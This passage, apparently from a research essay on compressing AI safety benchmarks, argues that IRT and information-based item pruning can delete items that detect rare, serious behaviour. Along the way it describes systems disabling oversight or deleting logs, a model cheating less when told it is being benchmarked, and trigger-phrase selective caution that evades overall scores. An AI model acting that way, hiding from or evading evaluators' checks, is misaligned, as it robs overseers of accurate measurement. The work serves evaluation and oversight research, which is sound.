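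Adaptive tests were shorter still. About ten items, a cut of 97–99%, were enough to estimate scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench (harmful requests) and on OR-Bench-Hard (harmless requests that look harmful). The errors were 18–34% lower than with ten random items, and the rank correlations were between 0.92 and 0.94.

Spagliardi and colleagues applied the adaptive method of Hofmann and colleagues to six safety benchmarks. They repeatedly set aside ten systems, fitted the IRT model to the rest, and checked how closely the short test reproduced the ranking of the ten by full score. Their target was an average rank correlation of 0.90. The table shows how many adaptively chosen items were needed to reach it, and how well the same number of randomly chosen items did.

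| Benchmark | Systems | Items | Adaptive items needed | Rank correlation, same number of random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | more than 3,000 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |

Adaptive testing shortened the benchmarks by between 80% (SimpleSafetyTests) and 99.9% (AIR-Bench). Fixed subsets did nearly as well, shortening AIR-Bench by 99.8% and the other benchmarks where the target was attainable and selection beat chance by 80–92%.

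On two benchmarks, choosing items had little or no advantage over picking them at random. On HarmBench, random items did as well as chosen ones. On SafetyBench, the adaptive method reached a correlation of only 0.82 with 3,000 items, whereas random items passed 0.90 with about 556. One possible reason is that the researchers set aside ten of the 29 systems and had to estimate the discrimination of more than 11,000 items from the other 19. But WMDP had the same small cohort and did not have this problem. Forcing a fixed subset to include items of every difficulty raised the correlation at 3,000 items to 0.91, which suggests that the unrestricted methods were selecting from too narrow a range of difficulty.

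These percentages are reductions in the number of items, not in cost. Running SafetyBench and WMDP in full on all 29 systems cost about $100, so a 90% saving on short questions like these is worth little to most evaluators. Neither safety study included long scenarios with tool use, which make batteries expensive.

### Items removed before the choosing starts

Both safety studies removed some items before measuring how informative the rest were. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped 188 items, 3.6% of their suite, as unanswered or invariant. A later system may still fail an item that every system in the cohort passes.

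Spagliardi and colleagues discarded every item whose scores had a variance of 0.01 or less across systems. If a proportion $p$ of the systems fail an item, the variance of its scores is $p(1-p)$. One failure among 82 systems gives a variance of 0.012, so in cohorts the size of theirs the filter removes only items that every system passes or every system fails.

The same threshold would do more damage in a larger cohort. Once the cohort reached 99 systems, it would delete items that exactly one system fails. In the invented population of 1,000 systems, an item that all ten dangerous systems fail and all the others pass has a variance of 0.0099. The filter would delete this perfect detector before anyone calculated its mutual information or Fisher information.

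### How much the choice of items adds

A short battery can work well because the evaluator chose good items, or because the full battery was so repetitive that almost any items would do. Comparisons with random subsets help tell these explanations apart, and they show that choosing items carefully matters mainly for very short tests.

In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, the advantage of adaptive selection on those individual benchmarks shrank from 18–34% with ten items to 4–21% with 25. With 50 items, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks. For a combined score across all eight, adaptive selection had 22% less error than random selection at 25 items, and random selection needed about 55 items to match that error. Beyond 100 items there was no clear difference between the two. A fixed test was better than a random one only between 10 and 50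 items.

In the study by Spagliardi and colleagues, the crossover point varied widely between benchmarks. The adaptive method kept its lead up to 38 items on AIR-Bench, 63 on SimpleSafetyTests, 234 on WMDP and 260 on Anthropic Red Team. They attribute the early crossover on AIR-Bench to its small number of highly discriminating items. An adaptive test uses these up quickly, and a larger random sample is likely to include some of them anyway.

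They suggest predicting the benefit of adaptive selection from how much discrimination varies between items, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. If a few items discriminate far better than the rest, finding them helps more. This ratio was 0.92 for AIR-Bench, 0.61 for HarmBench and 0.46 for SimpleSafetyTests. Adaptive selection helped on AIR-Bench and SimpleSafetyTests but not on HarmBench, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Comparing adaptive selection with random subsets is more reliable.

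How the evaluator combines the scores can matter more than which items remain. Models score well on OR-Bench-Hard by answering and on HarmBench by refusing, so a simple average cancels out part of the signal. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard, the rank correlation from 25 random items rose from 0.65 to 0.82. No item-selection method they tried raised the correlation for the original average by as much.

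The statistical method for predicting the full score also makes a large difference. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 systems on each and no more than 50 items per new system. The baseline was the average score on random items. Using regression on random items to predict the full score reduced the error by 37%. The best method from tinyBenchmarks, which also chooses its items, reduced it by 30%. Trying 10,000 random sets and keeping the one that predicted best raised the reduction only from 37% to 42%.

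Evaluators can also choose items without any model responses. In *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) measured how similar in meaning the prompts in four capability benchmarks were. They linked every pair of prompts that were more similar than a set threshold, then looked for the largest set of prompts with no links between them. With a strict threshold, this removed 64–82% of the prompts while keeping a rank correlation of 0.97–0.98 across 66 systems. With a loose threshold, the correlation fell to 0.67–0.81.

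On average, random subsets of the same size followed the full ranking slightly better than the text-based subsets did. But the text-based subsets were more evenly balanced between subject categories than 92–99% of the random ones. That could be useful in a safety battery, since the method doesn't drop a topic just because every system in the cohort behaves well on it.

But prompts with similar wording can produce different behaviour. Kjorvezir and colleagues found that closeness between prompts reflected their category and difficulty, but did not make them interchangeable. The method would treat one of the earlier pair of requests as redundant and drop it, because the two differ only in a note about developers reading the conversation.

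### Items on which systems disagree

*DISCO* runs the full benchmark on a cohort of systems, measures how much they disagree on each item, and keeps the items with the most disagreement. Rubinstein and colleagues show that, with the right measure of disagreement, this is the same as ranking items by a form of mutual information.

Suppose an evaluator picks one of $M$ systems at random and observes its response $Y$ to an item. The response provides some information about the system's full score $S$. If no two systems have the same score, then knowing the score is equivalent to knowing which system it is, so the response provides the same amount of information about both:

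$$I(Y;S)=H(Y)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(Y_m).$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the response when the system is unknown, and $H(Y_m)$ is the entropy of the response from system $m$. This is the formula for item–class mutual information when each of the $M$ systems is its own class with a share of $1/M$. It also equals the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the systems' response probabilities differ from their average.

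If each system responds to an item the same way every time, the second term is zero. The score is then the entropy of the pooled responses, which is highest when half the systems pass. Spagliardi and colleagues used this simpler version because developers of closed systems often don't release the response probabilities.

Information about a system's identity includes information about its class. If $M$ now stands for the identity of the system and $C$ for its class, then

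$$I(Y;M)=I(Y;C)+I(Y;M\mid C).$$

The last term measures how much the response reveals about which member of the class the system is. In the invented table of six systems, Burglary provides 1 bit about identity and 1 bit about class, while Myth provides 0.92 bits about identity and none about class. The *DISCO* rule would rank Myth almost as high as Burglary, but pruning by item–class mutual information would drop Myth. *DISCO* is therefore better suited to estimating each system's score, and item–class mutual information to sorting systems into groups.

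The result also has a weakness as a guide to predicting scores, because it treats them as unordered labels. Mistaking a system that scores 60% for one that scores 61% counts the same as mistaking it for one that scores 90%. The rule also rates each item separately, so its selection, like any ranked list, can fill up with rewordings of one question.

The rule worked well on multiple-choice questions. Rubinstein and colleagues used 424 systems, fitted their method to the older ones and tested it on the newer ones. The table shows their results for shortening MMLU, a test of general knowledge with about 14,000 questions. Every method used 100 questions except metabench, which needed 150.

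| Items | How the full score was predicted | Average error (percentage points) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Plain accuracy | 3.45 | 0.916 |
| tinyBenchmarks, best version | IRT combined with weighted accuracy | 2.08 | 0.927 |
| metabench | IRT ability and accuracy | 2.08 | 0.904 |
| Random | All responses, by random forest | 1.81 | 0.933 |
| Most disagreement | All responses, by random forest | 1.07 | 0.987 |

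(A random forest is a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees.) The last two rows differ only in the choice of items. Better prediction accounts for about two thirds of the reduction in error, in line with what Zhang and colleagues found. But the choice of items accounts for most of the improvement in ranking. Zhang and colleagues measured success by the error in the score, which would not have shown this. The figures in the last row use a simpler measure of disagreement than the formula's, but selecting items by the formula's measure gave the same rank correlation.

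The method depends on a large cohort. The rank correlation on MMLU was 0.987 when the method learned from 382 systems, 0.969 with 100, 0.844 with 30 and 0.787 with ten. Most safety cohorts are closer to the small end of that range. The original method also requires the probability a system gives to each of several fixed answers, so it cannot score open conversation or an agent's actions without further work.

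Spagliardi and colleagues also tried their simplified version on safety benchmarks. At the test lengths in the earlier table, it did slightly better than the adaptive method on SimpleSafetyTests (0.92 against 0.91) but worse on AIR-Bench (0.83 against 0.91) and WMDP (0.81 against 0.90).

### New systems, languages and tasks

A short battery is meant for systems outside the calibration cohort, so its results depend on how far the new systems resemble the old.

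Zhang and colleagues tested this by fitting each method to the weaker systems and predicting the scores of the strongest. In this test, none of the established methods consistently beat a plain average over random items. In an example with ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, regression on random items more than halved the error when the calibration systems covered the full range of accuracy. When no calibration system exceeded 80% accuracy, the regression's predictions became much worse for systems above that level. Across the experiments, predictions were worse for systems less similar to the calibration systems.

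One method kept an advantage over the plain average. It predicts a new system's response to every item, then uses the items the system has answered to measure and correct the average error in those predictions. The gain was modest and shrank as the new systems moved further ahead of the old.

Rubinstein and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. Their rank correlation was 0.987 when they split the systems by date and 0.986 when they split them at random, and they regard a split by performance as an artificial stress test. The two findings are compatible, because a newer system on a leaderboard isn't necessarily stronger or very different from older ones. But the stress test is more relevant to a safety evaluator, because the system that most needs testing is one that behaves unlike its predecessors.

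A short battery can also fail on new systems because its items' discriminations were poorly estimated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their cohort in half, fitted the IRT model to each half, and checked how well the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half discriminated in the other. These items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. In such a small cohort, some items seem to discriminate well only by chance, just as some score highly on mutual information by chance. Regularisation, which pulls extreme estimates towards typical values, raised the figures to 68% and 76%.

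Discrimination also changes when evaluators translate a benchmark. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 systems a mathematics benchmark in 11 languages and a general-knowledge benchmark, Global MMLU, in seven, and fitted separate IRT models for each language. On the mathematics benchmark, item difficulties correlated at about 0.5 between languages, but discriminations at only about 0.1. Noise alone doesn't explain this, since discriminations estimated from two halves of the systems in the same language correlated at 0.61.

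They then kept the half of the items with the most Fisher information at average ability and compared accuracy on those items with accuracy on the full set. On Global MMLU, selecting items with a model that included discrimination overstated accuracy by 8 percentage points for the systems used to choose the items and by 10 points for new systems. Also allowing for guessing raised the overstatement for new systems to 18 points. Both additions also made the rankings of new systems less accurate, with the typical rank correlation falling from 1.00 for difficulty alone to 0.83 with discrimination and 0.69 with guessing as well. Random items gave about 0.70.

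Dhar and colleagues tested only capabilities, in systems with fewer than 20 billion parameters, but a similar error in a safety battery would make systems look 10 or 18 points safer than they are. Evaluators should therefore never report the pass rate on selected items as the pass rate on the full battery. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoided this by fitting a curve that converts short-test results into full-battery scores, which corrects the error for systems like those in the calibration cohort.

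A more demanding test is to predict new systems' results on tasks they have never attempted. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, compiled a data set called WILD from the responses of 65 systems to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. They described each system by several abilities instead of one. Their adaptive test then chose the item that would most reduce uncertainty in its predictions for a target set of other items. After 16 items, it predicted accuracy on 112 unseen tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points.

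Krumdick and colleagues also accounted for the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a system reads and writes), since one task used 60 times as many per item as another. Choosing items by their information per expected token reduced the total needed for that level of accuracy from 141,000 tokens to 22,000. Choosing the items with the fewest tokens, regardless of information, did not work well. The approach should suit safety batteries that mix short questions with long scenarios, but the researchers tested only capabilities. Their rule favours items that depend on abilities shared by many tasks, so it would probably give low priority to a scenario about one unusual behaviour.

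### What counted as success

These studies judged their short batteries in different ways.

| Study | What the short battery had to predict | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | Full scores of held-out systems | Score error, then rank correlation |
| Spagliardi and colleagues | Order of ten held-out systems | Rank correlation |
| Rubinstein and colleagues | Full scores of newer systems | Score error and rank correlation |
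| Zhang and colleagues | Full scores of held-out systems | Score error |
| Dhar and colleagues | Full accuracy, within and across languages | Rank correlation, with score error as a check |
| Kjorvezir and colleagues | Order of 66 systems | Rank correlation |
| Krumdick and colleagues | Accuracy on unseen tasks | Score error |

Every measure in the table depends on total or average scores, which hardly change when a large battery loses items like Monitor. Suppose that 20 of 5,067 items test whether a system disables its operators' oversight, and that five of 192 systems fail all 20 while the rest pass them. Deleting the 20 items would change no system's score by more than 0.4 percentage points, less than half the lowest error on MMLU, 1.07 points. If each of the five then rose five places in the ranking, the rank correlation with the original order would still be 0.9999.

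A target of 0.90 allows much larger changes. Among ten systems, the least safe could climb three places and the correlation would still be 0.93. Coverage can also fall sharply without affecting the result. AIR-Bench 2024 has 314 risk categories, so a six-item test leaves at least 308 of them untested for any one system. Random selection doesn't ensure coverage either, since a random sample of 100 items from the invented battery would include at least one of the 20 oversight items only about a third of the time.

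Scoring can hide serious failures before anyone selects an item. On the four benchmarks that used an AI judge, Spagliardi and colleagues gave a response 1 if the judge put it in the safest category and 0 otherwise. A slightly careless answer and full help with a serious crime therefore both scored 0. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that this scoring discards information about severity.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that the chosen items may not remain informative for future systems, and they add in their summary of the work that these systems will need a new calibration. Neither team specifically warns that a short test could lose every item for a rare behaviour and still score well on their measures.

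In other experiments, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a narrow change in behaviour can have little effect on an overall score. They instructed systems to be as cautious as possible on HarmBench, either throughout the test, only in the category of harm where each system was weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. Caution throughout the test typically raised estimated ability by 1.69 units, while the two selective versions raised it by only 0.24 to 0.35.

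Checking whether a system fails items it should find easy, or passes items it should find hard, given its overall ability, was much better at detecting the selective changes. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary systems, this check caught 90% of the cases limited to one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It used 196 items, and worked about as well with 100 when the researchers repeated part of the experiment. Ten adaptive items would provide far fewer responses to check.

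Systems with the same abilities can behave quite differently. A 40-item test could distinguish all but 41 of the 8,911 possible pairs of 134 systems on at least one benchmark. The two systems in each of those 41 pairs still received different scores on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the suite. Some of that disagreement is noise, because a system's own scores also vary between runs, by about 3% of items with one judge and 25% with another. The rest is differences in behaviour that the short test could not detect.

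## Why items for rare, serious behaviour score low

In the invented population of 1,000 systems, the best possible safety item flags all ten dangerous systems and no others. It removes only 0.081 of the 1.07 bits of uncertainty about class membership, less than a fairly poor item about everyday requests does.

### The ceiling on a rare class

Suppose an item separates one class, with share $p$, from all the others, and the other classes all respond to it with the same probabilities. Let $D$ be 1 for members of that class and 0 for everyone else. Once the evaluator knows $D$, the response gives no further information about the class, so the item's mutual information with the class equals its mutual information with $D$:

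$$I(Y;C)=I(Y;D)=H(D)-H(D|Y)\le H(D)=h(p).$$

The inequality holds because the remaining uncertainty, $H(D|Y)$, can't be negative. The item reaches the upper bound only if you can always tell from its response whether a system belongs to the class.

An item can provide at most 0.47 bits about whether a system belongs to a class with a 10% share. This ceiling falls to 0.081 bits at 1% and 0.011 bits at 0.1%. If five systems in a cohort of 192 were dangerous, it would be 0.17 bits. Better writing or more careful judging cannot lift an item above these figures, because they depend only on how common the class is. Medical testing has the same limit. *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* stresses that the probability of disease before a test helps determine how much information the test can provide.

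The table below compares five items in the invented population, where 49.5% of systems are cautious, 49.5% are permissive and 1% are dangerous. The middle columns show how often systems in each class give the response that the item is meant to detect.

| Item | Cautious | Permissive | Dangerous | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good everyday item | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0.275 |
| Poor everyday item | 67% | 33% | 50% | 0.084 |
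| Perfect detector | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.081 |
| Detector with 2% false alarms | 2% | 2% | 100% | 0.053 |
| Detector that fires half the time | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0.035 |

The poor everyday item ranks above the perfect detector, even though an evaluator who used it to guess a system's class would be wrong about a third of the time. The system's answer to this item also leaves the probability that the system is dangerous unchanged at 1%.

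Items for rare, serious behaviour score low because mutual information is an average over all systems. In the formula that splits an item's score by class, the dangerous class has a divergence of $\log_2 100$, or 6.6 bits, on the perfect detector. This is large for an item scored 0 or 1, but the formula multiplies it by 0.01, the class's share of the systems. The other 990 systems together add only 0.014 bits, since a pass confirms what was already very likely.

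The two flawed detectors would also be useful in practice. The one with false alarms flags about 30 systems, ten of them dangerous, so a flag raises the probability of danger from 1% to 34%. The other finds five of the ten on average and never flags a safe system. But both score below the roughly 0.06 bits that the highest-scoring of 5,000 irrelevant items would reach by chance in a cohort of 192.

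Pruning by Fisher information has a similar weakness, because Fisher information contains the factor $P(1-P)$. Among systems of a given ability, this factor is 0.25 for an item that half of them pass and 0.0099 for an item that 99% pass, so the second item needs about five times the discrimination to be as informative as the first. An evaluator could choose items that are informative at low abilities, but this helps only if dangerous systems have low ability on the fitted scale, and a system that disables its logging but refuses burglary requests may not.

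### Rare systems and rare responses

A behaviour can be rare because few systems show it, even if those systems show it reliably, as the ten dangerous systems do. It can also be rare because every system shows it in only a few responses. The workarounds that Anthropic found in fewer than 0.01% of Mythos 5.1's monitored completions may be rare in this second way, if other systems behave the same way at a similar rate.

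If every class shows the behaviour equally often, the response is independent of the class, so the item's mutual information is exactly zero and more sampling would not raise it. When the behaviour is rare, even a large relative difference in rates yields little mutual information. If one of two equally large classes disables oversight once in 1,000 responses and the other once in 10,000, the item provides only 0.0003 bits, although systems in the first class are ten times as dangerous in this respect.

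A response table with one response per cell will probably show nothing at all. If all 192 systems disable oversight once in 1,000 responses, the chance that none does so in a single attempt is

$$0.999^{192}\approx 0.83.$$

In that case every system passes, and a filter for unvarying items deletes the column before anyone scores it. At one response in 10,000, the chance that every system passes rises to 98%. In the first case, exactly one system fails with a 16% chance. The table would then seem to show one bad system and 191 good ones, even though all 192 behave the same way.

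The way evaluators generate responses can hide the behaviour further. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a temperature of zero, at which a system picks its most likely continuation at each step. This reduces noise, which helps to fit a statistical model. But a response that appears once in 1,000 attempts at ordinary settings is rarely the most likely one, so a table of responses collected this way will usually miss it.

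Measuring such rates directly takes many responses. An evaluator needs about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 behaviour at least once. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million responses. They also note that existing methods for choosing informative subsets of items were designed for benchmarks on which systems still fail fairly often. Those methods may not suit a safety battery that nearly every system passes.

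Their experiments suggest that rare failures may be less random than they look. They generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers, then tested three small systems on them. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of one system's failures occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. They then learned which versions tend to cause failures, sampled those more often, and corrected for the uneven sampling. This reduced the number of responses needed to estimate the failure rate by a factor of up to 156.

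This evidence is a limited guide to safety. Kim and colleagues studied arithmetic, and for their main results they counted a failure only when a system did not answer correctly in a majority of 16 or 24 attempts. Majority voting filters out one-off slips, which makes failures look more systematic. Still, a failure rate of one in 1,000 could mean a small risk on every prompt or near-certain failure on one prompt in 1,000. The second is much more useful to an evaluator, who can add the failing prompt to the battery.

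A prompt that every system fails has a mutual information score of zero, just like a prompt that every system passes, because the results don't vary. An evaluator who only wants to sort systems into classes can ignore both prompts, but the one that every system fails should alarm an evaluator deciding whether any of them is safe to release.

### Deleting items before scoring them

Removing items on which every system scores the same is standard practice, and it loses nothing when ranking a fixed cohort. It does harm when evaluators then use the shortened battery to test other systems.

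Researchers shortening capability benchmarks have noticed half of this problem. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) describes a cleaning step for 43 benchmarks of systems that answer questions about images. It removes items on which every system gets full marks, along with those that systems can mostly answer without the image. Together the two filters delete 115,916 of 386,324 items, or 30%. But the cleaning step keeps items that every system gets wrong, because later systems may solve them. (A later stage rarely selects them, since they have no variance.)

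That asymmetry makes sense for capabilities, which usually improve. In a safety battery, the items most worth keeping are those that every current system passes, because later systems may fail them, but a rule copied from capability testing deletes those items.

Such rules can delete a large part of a battery when the cohort is small. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tests knowledge of early-grade literacy. All ten systems in the cohort answered the same 217 of its 377 English items correctly. In its Kiswahili version, 85 of the 157 removed items had perfect scores. Dropping items with perfect scores is reasonable for comparing those ten systems on literacy. But if 1% of systems disable oversight, a random cohort of ten has a 90% chance of containing none of them, so a unanimous pass on an oversight item would be weak evidence that the item is unnecessary.

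A minimum-variance filter also removes some items that do vary. Spagliardi and colleagues used one that deletes any item that about 1% of systems or fewer fail, so in a cohort of 99 or more systems, it deletes an item that only one system fails. In a cohort of 4,491, the size that Liu and colleagues started with, it would delete an item even if 45 systems failed it.

Doubling the cohort gives an evaluator twice as many chances to catch a system that disables its logging, but it also doubles the number of such systems that the filter will overlook. This is perverse, because a larger cohort should make rare behaviour easier to find. If all 192 systems show a behaviour once in 1,000 responses on average, and the filter deletes the item when fewer than two of them fail it, the item survives only about 1.6% of the time.

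Two further filters can remove the same items. According to *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026), which rebuilt the metabench procedure, metabench drops items that have near-zero variance, are excessively easy, or have low discrimination. On a safety benchmark, an item is easy if nearly every system behaves well on it. Discrimination here is the correlation between an item and the total score, which is simpler than the IRT parameter of the same name. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) uses the same kind of correlation and explains that it will be low for any item that nearly all systems pass or fail.

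We can calculate the perfect detector's correlation with the total score. For an item scored 0 or 1, the correlation is $d\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $d$ is the difference in average total between systems that pass the item and systems that fail it, measured in standard deviations of the total, and $q$ is the share of systems that fail. When $q$ is 1%, the square root is about 0.1. Even if the ten dangerous systems scored a full standard deviation below the rest, a conspicuous difference, the correlation would be only about 0.1. If they behaved like the other systems on everyday requests, it would be close to zero.

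Designers of tests for people use similar rules. *A Bifactor Measure of Societal Stigma Toward Eating Disorders and Obesity* reports cutting a questionnaire from 66 items to 55 by removing those with extreme averages, lopsided distributions or little variation. One deleted item was the statement that eating disorders can have serious physical health consequences. Nearly everyone agreed with it, so it didn't help measure how people's attitudes differ, which was the questionnaire's purpose. But it could have been essential in a questionnaire meant to find the few people who don't know that eating disorders are dangerous.

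### Bits do not measure harm

More data would not fix the perfect detector's low score, because 0.081 bits is the correct measure of how much the item reduces uncertainty about the class. An evaluator wants to prevent harm, but the formula contains only probabilities, so the score does not account for how serious the behaviour is.

Suppose the ten unusual systems were harmless and differed from the rest only in using British spelling. An item that identified them perfectly would also score 0.081 bits. The response table doesn't distinguish the two cases, so no statistic computed from it alone can rank the oversight item above the spelling item. The evaluator has to judge which difference matters.

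*Fifty years of Shannon information theory* traces the use of information measures in medical diagnosis to a 1971 paper by Good and Card. They wanted to maximise the expected utility of a diagnosis, taking account of the patient's condition and the costs of the process. Since those values are difficult to estimate, they proposed several substitutes, which they called "quasi-utilities", including mutual information. Such substitutes work tolerably well when all mistakes are about equally serious, but missing a dangerous system is worse than other mistakes.

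Choosing items by how many systems they help to classify correctly, instead of by mutual information, favours rare classes even less. With no items, an evaluator who guesses that every system in the invented population is cautious is right 49.5% of the time. The perfect detector raises this to 50.5% and the poor everyday item raises it to 66%, although the two items scored almost the same in bits.

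Psychological testing has long faced this problem. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than base rates alone. A base rate is how common a condition is in the group being tested. If a condition is rare, a clinician who always predicts its absence will nearly always be right, and relying on a fallible test can easily make the clinician less accurate.

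The detector with 2% false alarms classifies fewer systems correctly than no test at all. An evaluator who calls all 1,000 systems safe classifies 990 correctly. One who trusts the detector identifies all ten dangerous systems but wrongly flags about 20 safe ones, and so classifies only about 980 correctly. To improve on no test, the detector would need a false-alarm rate below about 1%. A detector that fires on only half the dangerous systems would need a rate below about 0.5%.

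Rosen, in *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, had used suicide to illustrate these limits and extended them to any infrequent behaviour. The limits can apply even when the outcome is not very rare. *Predictive validities* (2009) shows that, as the share of applicants who would succeed approaches 100%, that share eventually exceeds the share of correct decisions from any fallible admission test. Once more than 70% would succeed, a test that correlated at 0.5 with success had a share of correct decisions below the share who would succeed, at every admission rate except the lowest.

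Of the 30 systems that the detector flags, 20 are not dangerous, so blocking all 30 would do a lot of unnecessary damage. An evaluator can instead treat a flag as a reason to look more closely. Reading the transcripts of 30 systems is far less work than investigating all 1,000, and the 30 include all ten dangerous ones.

The accuracy standard gives the wrong answer because it counts a missed dangerous system and a false alarm as one error each. Using the detector catches ten dangerous systems that would otherwise be missed, but adds about 20 false alarms. Leaving aside the cost of running the item, the detector is therefore worth using if missing a dangerous system is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm. Almost any evaluator would consider missing a system that disables oversight to be far worse than that.

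Counting all mistakes equally is itself a judgement about how serious they are, and an implausible one for a safety battery. Scoring items in bits is therefore not a neutral way to avoid disagreement about seriousness. The comparison also shows that evaluators need little agreement. One who considers the worse mistake ten times as serious as the other and one who considers it 10,000 times as serious would both keep the detector. They could include these judgements in the selection by weighting classes or mistakes by seriousness.

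Meehl and Rosen also complained that published studies of psychological tests almost never reported base rates, so readers could not tell whether a test improved on guessing. The complaint applies to AI too, because nobody knows what share of AI systems would disable oversight, and the share in a cohort depends on which systems an evaluator happened to include. Halving the cohort's share from 1% to 0.5% lowers the perfect detector's score from 0.081 to 0.045 bits.

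### What greedy selection can rescue

Greedy selection gives rare-behaviour items a better chance than ranking by individual scores does, because everyday items repeat each other's information and add less as the battery grows. The detector shares almost no information with other items, so its value hardly falls.

Suppose the pool contains one perfect detector and many copies of the good everyday item, all independent within each class. The table shows what each kind of item would add at each step.

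| Place in the battery | Next everyday item adds (bits) | Perfect detector would add (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.275 | 0.081 |
| 2nd | 0.182 | 0.081 |
| 3rd | 0.133 | 0.080 |
| 4th | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| 5th | 0.074 | 0.077 |

Greedy selection picks four everyday items and then the detector, because the first four mostly establish whether a system is cautious or permissive but give almost no information about whether it is dangerous. Ranking items individually would place the detector below every everyday item in the pool, however many there were. Such items are therefore lost partly because they are ranked individually, and an evaluator can avoid that part of the problem by using greedy selection, without making any judgement about harm.

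The rescue depends on the statistical model having a separate class for the dangerous systems. If a two-class fit puts all ten dangerous systems in the permissive class, the detector's score falls from 0.081 to 0.010 bits. If the fit divides them equally between the two classes, the score is zero and greedy selection gains nothing by choosing the item at any step. One of these outcomes is likely in real cohorts, because BIC tends to leave a handful of dangerous systems in a larger class when the battery has far more items than the cohort has systems.

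The judge also has to be accurate. A 2% false alarm rate moves the detector from fifth place to seventh. A detector that fires half the time, as many realistic scenarios might, comes ninth. These delays are small when the everyday items in the pool all measure the same thing, but they grow when systems differ in many ways.

Suppose ordinary systems divide along ten unrelated lines, such as cautious or permissive and flattering or blunt, and each line has its own supply of good items. Suppose too that dangerous systems divide along these lines in the same way. Greedy selection then takes four items for each line and picks the perfect detector 41st. A battery of 25 items, the length of each fixed test that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built, would leave the detector out. A stopping rule can have the same effect in a much simpler pool. If the evaluator in the earlier example stopped once the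 next item would add less than 0.1 bits, the battery would contain three everyday items and no detector.

Even when greedy selection picks a detector, it picks only one. A second perfect detector would add no information because, under the model, the first already determines whether a system is dangerous. If the pool has 20 scenarios about disabling oversight and the same five systems fail all of them, greedy selection keeps one and discards the other 19. The shortened battery would then have only one scenario for detecting the behaviour, and a future system that leaves the logging tool on but deletes the logs afterwards would pass it.

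## Behaviours the calibration cohort cannot show

Greedy selection can keep an item that detects dangerous behaviour only if at least one system in the calibration cohort fails it. If every system passes, the item has zero mutual information with any set of classes and adds no information to any set of items already chosen. No other rule that relies on the response table alone would do better, because the table contains no example of the behaviour.

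### Classes with no members in the cohort

If a class makes up a share $p$ of the population and the cohort is $n$ independent draws from that population, the chance that the cohort contains no member of the class is $(1-p)^n$. The table applies this formula to the cohorts in the two studies that shortened safety benchmarks.

| Cohort | Systems | Chance of no member of a 1% class | Share that would leave a 5% chance of no member |
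|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 192 | 15% | 1.5% |
| Spagliardi and colleagues, three benchmarks | 77 | 46% | 3.8% |
| Spagliardi and colleagues, two benchmarks | 29 | 75% | 9.8% |

As the last column shows, an evaluator who tests 29 systems and finds none that disables oversight can't rule out that nearly one system in ten would. A cohort needs about 300 independent systems to have a 95% chance of including a member of a 1% class, and more if some are near copies of each other. If the 192 systems were equivalent to 50 independent ones, the chance of missing such a class would rise from 15% to 61%.

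Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that future systems will come from the same population as the cohort. A new training method can give every system trained with it a behaviour that no earlier system had. Before the method came into use, the class with that behaviour had a share of zero, so even a perfect estimate from 10,000 older systems would not have predicted it.

A recent test may be an example. In November 2026, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested two Anthropic systems in an environment designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without this line at the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line cut the share of attempts in which Fable 5.2 took a shortcut from 34% to 7%, but for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. According to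 peralice, Fable 5.2 seems to be the first system whose cheating depends on such a statement, though the work took only a couple of days and the result is very tentative.

Suppose a battery had included this scenario both with and without the line. In a cohort of systems like Fable 5.1, the two versions would have given almost the same results, so an evaluator removing near-duplicates would have had little reason to keep both. If only the version with the line had survived, cheating would seem to have fallen from 53% in Fable 5.1 to 7% in Fable 5.2. In the version without the line, it fell from 57% to 34%. Dropping either version would also have hidden that Fable 5.2 behaves differently when the prompt mentions a benchmark.

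### Behaviour that needs the right conditions

The calibration data can miss bad behaviour even in a system that belongs to the cohort, if the behaviour occurs only in long tasks, with certain tools or after a particular cue. The system passes any item that lacks that condition.

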